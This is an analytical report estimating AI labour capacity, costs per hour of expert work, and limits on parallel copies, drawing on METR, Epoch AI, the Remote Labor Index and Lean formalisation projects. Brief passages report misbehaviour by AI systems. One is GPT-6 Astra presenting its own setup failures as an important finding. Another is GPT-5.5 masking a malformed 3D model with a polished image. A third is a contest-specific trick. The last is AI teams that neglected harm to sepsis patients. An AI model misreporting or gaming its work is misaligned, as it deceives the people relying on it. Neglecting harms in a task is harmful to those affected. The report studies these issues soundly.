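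The last column below is again this report's own calculation. It assumes that each developer uses half of its hardware to run models and that each H100e supports about 15 workers, as in the October 2025 estimate.

| Developer | Million H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 9 |
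| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4 |

Epoch AI reports that an assumed share of half is about right for OpenAI in 2025. It is probably too high for Anthropic, which spent most of its computing budget that year on research and training. On these assumptions, the five developers together had the capacity of about 45 million workers, and they have expanded since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and reports that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

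Better hardware data hardly narrows the range for the number of workers. The interval for OpenAI's hardware now spans a factor of less than two, whereas the original interval for its workers spanned a factor of 750. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about d, which more precise chip counts can't reduce.

### What the count leaves out

The count covers only tasks that AI can do, and even on those it can include work that people did. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, which was 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025. If half of all attempts fail, and a failure uses as many tokens as a success, each usable result takes twice the tokens and the number of workers halves. Somebody also has to notice the failures. Newer models can manage longer tasks, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that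 people intervened at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

Counting workers also assumes that a given amount of AI work always replaces the same amount of human work. METR (2026) tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, worth $2,400. It then gave AI agents large budgets for the same problem and looked for the break-even point, the amount of spending at which human labour would have achieved as much. For the agents it tested, that point fell between zero and about $3,000. At $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of human work, so the best agents could replace a person for two or three days. Beyond that, the person would have made more progress for the same money. METR calls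 the runs preliminary and its agents' setup inefficient, though it doubts that a cheaper setup would change the break-even point much.

Tokens are also poor units of work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 real software problems four times each. Token use on the same problem varied by up to 30 times, though the largest of a model's four token counts was typically about twice the smallest. Experts had estimated how long each problem would take a professional developer, but their estimates only weakly predicted token use (rank correlation 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

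More tokens did not reliably bring more success. Bai and colleagues found that the expensive runs often opened and edited the same files repeatedly, and that accuracy levelled off as costs rose. Two of the models used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Dividing a company's total token output by a fixed number of tokens per worker would count this waste as extra workers. Customers' token use can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI estimates from a report on Meta that its employees each use about a million output tokens per day. At the speed of human thought, this would give every employee four digital colleagues, but it doesn't show that Meta gets five people's work from each employee.

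A count of workers doesn't specify how many instances are running or how fast. Epoch AI takes 35 output tokens a second as the slowest speed that users will accept. At that speed, an instance running around the clock writes 3 million tokens a day, which equals the output of 13 workers if measured by the speed of thought, but 0.4 to 4 if measured by the timed tasks. Speed also affects what the workers can achieve. Seven million workers could be seven million instances at human speed or 700,000 at ten times human speed. If each step of a ten-week project depends on the one before, only the faster instances could finish it in a week.

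Working hours can change the count by a factor of three. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimates that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, the 4 million H100 equivalents installed by the end of 2024 could do the work of at most 8 million people at any moment. But chips can run 24 hours a day and people work eight, so the chips could match the daily work of up to 24 million people.

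Some companies instead count how long their agents run, which is easier to measure but an even worse guide to output. OpenAI reports that by August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. An agent that takes eight hours to do a one-hour job adds a full day to the agent total, far more than one that does the same job in five minutes.

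### Translation and debugging

Translation shows how few tokens a day's work can take. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union* reports that the European Union's Translation Centre generally expects a contractor to translate up to ten pages a day, at 1,500 characters a page without spaces. That is 3,000 words at about five characters a word. McKay (2011), in *Webinar question*, gives a similar figure of 2,000 to 3,000 words a day for agency translators. A model can write 3,000 words of English in about 4,000 tokens, a sixtieth of the estimate based on the speed of thought and at most 0.5% of the estimates based on the timed tasks. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would match the daily output of almost 5 billion translators.

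There is far too little text to translate to keep the AI workers occupied. Where a customer wants a person to check the result, the speed of checking also limits output. The Translation Centre expects a contractor to correct up to 15 pages of machine translation a day for thorough editing and up to 20 for light editing. At those rates, each translator's output rises by 50% to 100%, however many tokens are available.

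A long debugging job takes far more tokens, mainly because the model keeps rereading the job's history. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the agent worked in rounds, and the model received the full history so far in each one. Suppose every round adds 2,000 tokens of program text, test results and reasoning. After 50 rounds the history is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 2.6 million tokens. Doubling the rounds to 100 roughly quadruples the reading, to about 10 million. This rereading partly explains why Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as conversations about code.

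Eight one-hour jobs may take far fewer tokens than one eight-hour job, as *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* points out. Its figures also show how uncertain the number of tokens in a full day's work is. It originally assumed about 140 million tokens per working day, but cut this to about 10 million after publication, when a reader pointed out the data on real analyst work.

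METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt at a task, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. If an agent uses 5 million tokens on a debugging job that takes a person 2.7 hours, it would need about 15 million to do a person's full working day of debugging. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough to do the work of about 1.3 million human debuggers, whereas the same number of tokens would be enough to do the work of almost 5 billion translators.

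## The cost of an hour of expert work done by AI

The hourly cost of AI is the cost of having an AI do work that would take a person one hour. If a model does a three-hour job for $6, its hourly cost is $2, even if it finishes in ten minutes. The second premise, that a running copy does expert work for less than an expert earns, holds wherever this cost, including failed attempts and checking, is below the expert's hourly pay. On many software tasks it is far below. But where much of the AI's work fails and a person has to check all of it, the AI can cost more than the expert even if its tokens are nearly free.

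### Token prices and task costs

The cost of AI work can refer to three different figures. The first is the price of a token, the unit of text that developers charge for. The second is what customers pay for a task at a fixed level of ability, meaning one that some model could already do. This cost falls about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The third is the cost of the hardest task that the newest model can do, which may rise at the same time because harder tasks usually take more tokens.

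Anthropic's Claude Fable shows how token prices and task costs can diverge. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the newest version costs a fifth less than the previous one, at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10, and $40 per million output tokens, down from $50. But O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that the model generated 275 million tokens over nine sets of tests by the testing company Artificial Analysis, almost four times the median for competing systems. The average task cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes.

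Whether $26.54 is cheap depends on how long a person would take to do the same task. An engineer paid $120 an hour costs $480 for a four-hour task, 18 times as much as the model, but only $20 for a ten-minute task, which is less than the model costs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) judge in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

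Models with similar abilities can also differ widely in how many tokens they use. On the 122 professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Opus generated 21.5 million tokens and Astra 5.1 million. At the same price per token, Opus's output would cost about four times as much.

Rereading can make long tasks cost more per hour of human work than short ones. At $8 per million tokens, the reading in the debugging example above costs about $20 for 50 rounds and $81 for 100. If 50 rounds do one hour of a person's work and 100 rounds do two, the hourly cost doubles from about $20 to $40. Anthropic charges less for text that the model has recently processed, so bills would be lower, but they would still grow faster than the length of the task.

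Customers also pay more for faster output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, has grown exponentially for years. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the hourly cost of reaching those horizons was growing too. If so, models would be able to do week-long tasks some time before anyone could afford to use them that way.

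Ord worked from a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the money spent on running it. Let B be the budget for each task, and H(B) the time horizon the model reaches with that budget. The hourly cost is then

c(B) = B / H(B)

With a very small budget, a model can finish almost nothing. At first, extra money lengthens its horizon more than proportionally, so the hourly cost falls. Later, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon, and the hourly cost rises. The hourly cost is lowest at the budget where 1% more money lengthens the horizon by 1%, which Ord calls the model's sweet spot. On a chart with logarithmic scales, every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of one, so he could locate the sweet spot by finding the lowest-cost line that touches the model's curve.

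He also marked a saturation point for each model, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At that rate, doubling the budget would lengthen the horizon by about 7%. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as he acknowledges, but it roughly matches where the curves appear to level off.

Ord gives these hourly costs:

| Worker | Cheapest figure given | Near the limit of its ability |
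|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

The engineer's hourly cost stays roughly the same, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models cost much less than she does on tasks well within their ability. On tasks near their limits, which they fail half the time, GPT-5 costs as much as the engineer and o3 costs nearly three times as much.

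Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that higher spending explained part of METR's trend. He was wary of the OpenAI figures because METR had only estimated those models' prices, and the true costs could be several times lower. The chart also covered few models, and some of their curves turned up sharply at the end because the models did not submit their answers until the last moment.

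### Costs of individual attempts

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual attempts and found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen as models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours. For each model, it took solved tasks close in length to the model's time horizon and divided the cost of the tokens used by what a person would have cost. For recent models the ratio was about 3%, or $3.60 an hour against an engineer's $120.

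The reply also tested whether progress depended on high spending, by counting an attempt as a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human price. The time horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, both with no cost limit and with a limit of one thirty-second of the human price.

The two analyses disagree mainly because Ord used the budget and the reply used what models actually spent. The budget B is the most an agent may spend on any one task, and most tasks use far less. A model's horizon depends on its results across tasks of all lengths, so a few expensive successes on four-hour tasks can lengthen a horizon that is still under two hours. Dividing a budget large enough to pay for those successes by the much shorter horizon overstates the hourly cost of typical tasks. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours,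 but its median success on tasks of that length cost $1.29. Depending on the model, the budget method gave between nine and 64 times the median cost of successful tasks, and an error that varies this much can also distort a trend.

Prices explain some of the rest. METR's chart priced o3 and GPT-5 as if they cost as much per token as o1, an earlier and particularly expensive OpenAI model. GPT-5 and o3 contribute much of the upward trend in Ord's analysis.

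The reply gives the better estimate of what a successful task typically costs. Its 3% is still somewhat low, because it leaves out failed attempts and because the tasks a model solves are probably the cheaper ones of their length. Including failures raised the ratio for several models that reason at length, but the ratio still showed no upward trend. Ord is also right that a given model eventually gains little from a larger budget. Both analyses use software tasks that METR can mostly score automatically, so neither includes the cost of a person checking the work.

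### The budget at which people become the better buy

The NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest described earlier, shows how much diminishing returns reduce the value of AI work on tasks where progress is a matter of degree. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the level of spending beyond which a person would achieve more than the agent for the same money.

Contestants train the model to a fixed standard on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR compared its interview-based estimate of the human cost with an AI model's review of the winning entries, and rounded it to $2,500 for each further 1%. If A(x) is the percentage improvement that an agent has made after spending x dollars, its expenditure horizon is the budget E at which

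A(E) = E / 2,500

METR started its agents from the record of March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds. It gave each of six models up to $10,000, five days and the use of 32 GPUs. The budget covered both tokens and experiments, and experiments took 70% to 90% of it in most runs. The human figure includes only labour, because the contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

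Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will see some improvements that are only luck. METR therefore tested each claimed improvement with at least 40 repeat runs. The gains reported by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so both models had expenditure horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly what a person achieves with one or two successful entries.

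These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, which METR considers very uncertain:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Some of the measured progress was also of little use. The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and would have accepted those that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed gain and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped updating part of the model when training had almost reached the target, a trick fitted closely to this contest. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to the same few settings.

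A sensible buyer would stop paying the agent well before its expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent makes a 1% improvement for the first $500 and then needs $2,750 to gain another 0.3%. Its horizon is $3,250, because a person would also achieve 1.3% for that money. But the first 1% would have cost $2,500 in human labour, so using the agent for that part saves $2,000. A person could then make the next 0.3% improvement for $750. On problems like this, it is cheapest to use the agent for the improvements it finds easily and a person for the rest.

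The measure also works only if agents' returns diminish faster than people's. If a future agent kept improving the program at less than $2,500 per 1%, people would not become the better buy at any budget. Developers have already released models that are stronger than the ones METR tested and may have longer horizons.

### Failed attempts and checking

An employer pays for an AI's failures as well as its successes. The failures add little to the cost of each success when they are rare and each attempt is cheap. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on programming tasks in Rails, a framework for building web applications. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, which cost $75 in total. That is $1.19 per run and $1.29 per success, so failures added ten cents to the cost of each success.

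Checking can cost far more than the tokens. Let a be the cost of one attempt, r the cost of checking it and p the chance that it succeeds. If the employer keeps trying until an attempt passes the check, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost of an accepted result is

(a + r) / p

Consider a job that takes a specialist four hours at $120 an hour, or $480. An attempt by the AI costs $15, about 3% of that. Checking takes the specialist 48 minutes, which costs $96. The cost per accepted result at two success rates is:

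| | 80% success | 20% success |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per accepted result | 1.25 | 5 |
| Cost of running the AI | $19 | $75 |
| Cost of checking | $120 | $480 |
| Total | $139 | $555 |
| Specialist doing the job | $480 | $480 |

At an 80% success rate, using the AI saves more than two-thirds of the specialist's pay. At 20%, it costs $555, which is more than paying her to do the job, and $480 of that is for checking. Even a free model would only break even at that rate, because checking five attempts would take her as long as doing the job herself.

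In practice, attempts at the same task don't all have the same chance of success. In Kryukov and Petrov's test there were 21 tasks and 63 runs, or three runs per task, and Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the tasks at least once. The one it never solved therefore accounts for three of its five failures. An employer may do better to let the AI try once and hand the job to the specialist if it fails. The average cost is then a + r + (1 − p) × w, where w is the specialist's price for the job. In the example this gives $207 at 80% success and $495 at 20%. The AI saves money under either arrangement only if

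p > (a + r) / w

which here means a success rate above 23%.

METR's results suggest how this threshold limits the length of task worth giving to an AI. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, and is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, it succeeds 25% of the time on tasks twice that long and 6% of the time on tasks four times that long. METR's data fit about equally well with a pattern in which agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. In one version of this pattern, they succeed 16% of the time at four times the horizon.

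If the costs of running the model and checking its work grow in proportion to the task's length, the success rate drops to the 23% threshold when a task is 2.1 times as long as the model's time horizon on the first pattern, and 2.9 times on the second. Making the tokens free would raise these multiples only to 2.3 and 3.3. A longer time horizon or quicker checking would help much more. Programmers can often check code by running automated tests, so software is among the kinds of expert work that AI is most likely to do cheaply.

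These calculations assume that the checker notices every mistake. If she instead misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs the employer $5,000, this adds an average of $100 to each attempt when the AI succeeds 80% of the time and $400 when it succeeds 20% of the time. In medicine or structural engineering, where a missed mistake can cost far more, the expected damage could easily exceed all the other costs.

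### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Most are outside software, such as architectural plans, product designs and animated advertisements. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's and count the project as automated if a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, the projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and were worth just over $144,000 in total. That is about $600 per project and $21 an hour, so an AI has to be much cheaper to compete with these freelancers than with an engineer paid $120 an hour.

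When the index first appeared in 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites figures Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

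The Center for AI Safety also published its spending limits, which were $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. These give an upper limit on the cost of each accepted project:

| Model | Accepted projects | Most it could have spent on all 240 | Most per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 20 | $12,000 | $600 |
| Fable 5 | 38 | $36,000 | $950 |
| Fable 5.2, if the limit was also $150 | 99 | $36,000 | $360 |

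The actual costs were lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough for most projects to finish without reaching them. Still, Fable 5 may have cost more per accepted project than the $600 an average freelancer charged. At a limit of $150 and a price of $600, an AI is sure to save money only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time, not counting the cost of checking its work. Fable 5's success rate was below this level in July, and Fable 5.2's was well above it in November. This comparison assumes the accepted projects were of average value. If they were mostly the smaller ones, the AI saved less.

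Checking the AI's work adds to these costs, and the Center for AI Safety found that it could not yet leave the checking to another AI. It built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected the work as a client would, and adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, the judge accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. However, it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

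The judge failed partly because checking this work takes many of the same skills as doing it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and malformed. To notice this, a checker has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at its geometry. AI review is still useful before a person sees the work. The Center for AI Safety got better results when it had a second agent criticise each project and send it back for revision.

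These results also show why a single hourly cost for AI can be misleading. Models do worse on METR's software tasks as the tasks get longer, but in the Remote Labor Index their success rate was no lower on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. The hourly cost is therefore a few dollars for one kind of work and undefined for another, where no amount of spending produces an acceptable result.

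### Work at a research organisation

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's work to the standard it expects of employees. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If an employee had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

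Some of the mistakes would have taken an expert to find. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a token limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to check the experiment's setup, which takes longer than reading the conclusions.

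AI work that falls short of the standard can still save money if correcting it is quicker than starting again. Suppose a report takes a researcher ten hours. If she can check an AI's draft in one hour and fix it in four, the draft halves her labour. If checking takes two hours and she then has to spend nine repeating the analysis, she loses an hour. Hong and colleagues say that such drafts can be helpful but that a person still has to evaluate them and fix each mistake.

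The saving becomes much larger once the work is reliable enough to use without revision. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. Newer models have not yet reached that standard on the remaining work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

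Tests of this kind also leave out the work of defining the task. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests, including OpenAI's GDPval. They found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained, and concluded that high scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs from start to finish. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, the agent receives a written brief and the client's files. Somebody had to decide what the client wanted, write the brief and gather the files. When an employer does this work for an AI, those hours add to the cost of using it.

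## Whether more copies produce proportionally more work

If one instance of a model can prepare a small firm's tax return, a thousand instances can prepare a thousand returns in the same time. Each return can be prepared independently, so output grows in proportion to the number of copies until there are no more chips or clients. Much expert work is like this, including most translations, contract reviews and medical consultations, and the third premise holds for such work. But a thousand instances working on the same return would finish it hardly any sooner than one.

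Research is the most important case of many workers tackling one problem. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many robots, because it can do everything twice. But two research teams that do the same work produce the same ideas. Ideas are non-rival, meaning any number of people can use the same one, so the second set is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the problem into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

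### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to predict how much extra processors will speed up a program, applies to any job in which some steps depend on others. If workers can share a fraction p of the job, and there are s workers, the job gets faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a job takes one instance 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are steps that must be done in sequence, copies can share only the other 90 hours of work.

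| Copies | Hours to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 9.9 |

Adding copies can't make this job more than ten times faster. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 saves about 50 minutes. A faster model would help more, since doubling the speed of every copy would cut the ten sequential hours to five. Liang (2026) points out in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that steps that need a person's judgement can also form the sequential part.

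Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 small programming tasks, assigned to agents in advance. In one version 18 of the tasks were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in a third 16 depended on one another. For five agents, the law limits the speed-ups to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively. Teams gained most in the first version and almost nothing in the third. Even in the first version they fell short of the limit overall, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close.

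The sequential fraction depends partly on how the work is organised. When Anthropic had several agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, they could easily work in parallel while many tests were failing, because each agent could take a different test. They got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one huge task. The solution was to have an established compiler handle a random selection of the kernel's files and the new compiler handle the rest, so that agents could look for faults in different files at the same time.

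### The apple-picking model

Even without any waiting, a second run of an agent may add much less than the first. METR asks why a company can't run an agent twice and get twice the gain, if the agent can improve a program more cheaply than a person for the first $1,000. Its apple-picking model treats possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach apples at every height, while agents pick quickly but reach only the low branches.

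Say there are 100 possible improvements, of which an agent can find only 20, and each run finds 60% of those that remain. The first run finds 12, the second about five and the third about two. After n runs the total is

20 × (1 − 0.4^n)

which never exceeds 20. A person may work more slowly but can go on to the other 80. Agents therefore do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, as METR found in the model-training contest.

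The model also predicts that earlier work by agents lowers the return on further runs, while earlier work by people doesn't change how agents compare with people. People pick from the whole tree, so the share of low-hanging apples stays about the same. An agent picks the low apples and leaves few for the next agent. A company that has already run one AI model over its software would then gain more from a better AI model, which can reach higher, than from more copies of the old one. METR doesn't intend the apple-picking model to be taken literally, and it fits best where progress consists of many small, separate improvements.

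Measurements of AI teams also point to diminishing returns. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of AI research agents, predicts performance on a scale from 0 to 100 from the number of subagents, N, and the running time, t:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The constants α, β and γ come from experiments. Once N is large, going from 100 subagents to 1,000 adds about as much to g as going from 10 to 100. But the designers chose a formula with diminishing returns built in, so its form is weaker evidence than the measurements it summarises.

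Extra agents reduce performance on some problems. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance on exam-style questions typically rose and then fell as the number of agents increased. On abstract algebra and formal logic, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B dropped by 27% between one agent and eight, because redundant and conflicting arguments disrupted chains of reasoning. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents.

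### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to miss the same things. Suppose each of five reviewers overlooks a dangerous clause in one contract out of ten. If their mistakes were independent, all five would overlook the same clause once in 100,000 contracts. If they are copies that all misunderstand the same legal term, all five may overlook it in nearly one contract out of ten, and the client learns little more from five matching reviews than from one. Repeated runs do catch random slips, such as a skipped line, because these differ between runs.

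Statisticians have a formula for this loss of information. If ρ is the correlation between any two of N answers, the number of independent answers that would be worth as much is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between copies is 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent ones and 100 copies are worth 4.8. No number of copies is worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is five in this case.

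Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used this formula to study teams of up to 30 instances. In their main experiments, instances of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question alone and then twice more after seeing the other instances' answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, the instances agreed almost completely before any discussion, and 30 of them gave about as much diversity as one. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 instances had an effective size of about six when each reconsidered only its own answer, but 1.8 when they saw one another's answers.

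Some of this agreement is harmless, since instances that are all correct also agree. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also found a fixed ceiling on effective team size when they measured whether instances were right or wrong on the same questions. Instances improved their accuracy by up to 18 percentage points when they reconsidered their answers on their own. Discussion added little to this, as accuracy after debate differed by at most three points from accuracy after reconsidering alone. Among the changes they tested, only mixing different models lowered the maximum redundancy. Most of their models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

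Trammell thinks the similarity between copies would remain a problem in much stronger models. Even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, he writes, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a model's weights are far easier to alter than a brain.

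### Two very large proofs

Many copies have been very useful in formalisation, the rewriting of a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean so a computer can check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports the formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many small errors in the published arguments, and 34 more noteworthy problems that the project had to resolve.

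In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents completed it in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected it to take years. Formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, one component of the classification of finite simple groups, took 15 people six years, according to Han's article *AI写下近百万行代码* (China Science Daily, 2026).

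Many copies can work on formalisation at once because it divides into thousands of small statements and Lean checks the proofs. An agent can use a statement that another agent hasn't yet proved, so the two can work at the same time even though one result depends on the other. Lean rejects a wrong proof even if many copies accept it, which keeps shared mistakes in reasoning out of the result. Using Lean also largely removes the cost of checking, which in other expert work can exceed the cost of running the model. Lean can't check whether a statement means what mathematicians intend, so Anthropic also confirmed that its version of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, the standard Lean library.

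The agents also had a plan to follow. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the agents working on the classification started from a blueprint drawn from papers and books in which people had already worked out the proof. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks the result shows only what formalisation can now do and nothing about mathematics itself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A team looking for an unknown proof can't divide the work so neatly, because nobody knows yet which intermediate statements are true or useful.

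Even with a plan, copies needed organising. Anthropic's early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links every statement to those it depends on, so agents can see which statements are ready to prove.

FormaTheoria is a Chinese project that has formalised four theorems on the way to the classification. Its network of proofs has 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependent statements has 458 levels. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depended on, no number of agents could speed up the work more than 66-fold. Han reports an actual speed-up of 4.2-fold from running independent tasks in parallel. To avoid conflicts, the system made changes that might affect the whole project one at a time.

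In November, Martin and colleagues had 1,000 agents formalise Fermat's Last Theorem again (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). The agents took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time, and used a third as many output tokens. The two runs aren't directly comparable, because the new agents used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved.

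The September team generated about 23 million tokens an hour and the November team about 70 million. If "dozens" means fewer than a hundred, the November team was more than ten times as large but produced tokens only about three times as fast. Agents may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean or for instructions. The November team also needed fewer tokens, which accounts for the rest of the ninefold speed-up. The newer model and the ready-made lemmas probably explain much of the reduction.

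### Responsibility that nobody takes

When no program can check the whole result, a team may complete every part of a job but neglect its overall goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both with these patients, so the agents had to choose a compromise. In each team, a manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

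The share of sepsis cases caught was lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 36 with Opus 4.7 and about 35 with Opus 4.6, but only one to five with two less capable models. But in a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

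Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of single agents' advantage. The link was much weaker on the recommender.

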